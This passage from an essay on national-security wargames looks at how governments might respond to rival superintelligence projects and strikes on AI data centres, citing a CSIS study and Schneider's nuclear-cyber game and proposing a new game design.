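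These studies are mostly about crises in general, and none of the games described here starts with an attack on an AI project. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a series of games in early 2023 that came closer to the subject. Researchers varied what experienced national security professionals knew about a rival's military AI, and this made no observable difference to the players' strategy. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects governments to treat AI as just another military technology. But the players were considering a rival that used AI in its armed forces, not one about to build superintelligence, and their own data centres had not been bombed.

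Schneider's game is more relevant to the fear that China might use its nuclear weapons early if it thought American superintelligence would soon make them useless. The teams whose weapons were at risk didn't use them early. But the cyber weapon they faced might stop working, and they could hope to repair the weakness it exploited. A government that expected to lose its deterrent permanently might be less willing to wait. The game also suggests that an American government that thought it could disable China's nuclear forces might become more willing to attack them.

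Researchers could test the question more directly by giving teams the role of a nuclear-armed government that has just lost a data centre to a rival's missiles, and telling half of them that the project was vital to the country's survival. They could also vary whether the attacker had paused its own AI project, and let the two sides play several rounds against each other. The results could show whether the target's importance changes the response as much as was assumed in the earlier example of a vital facility, but they wouldn't give the real probability of nuclear war. If the game simulates a strike on China, at least some of the players should be Chinese.
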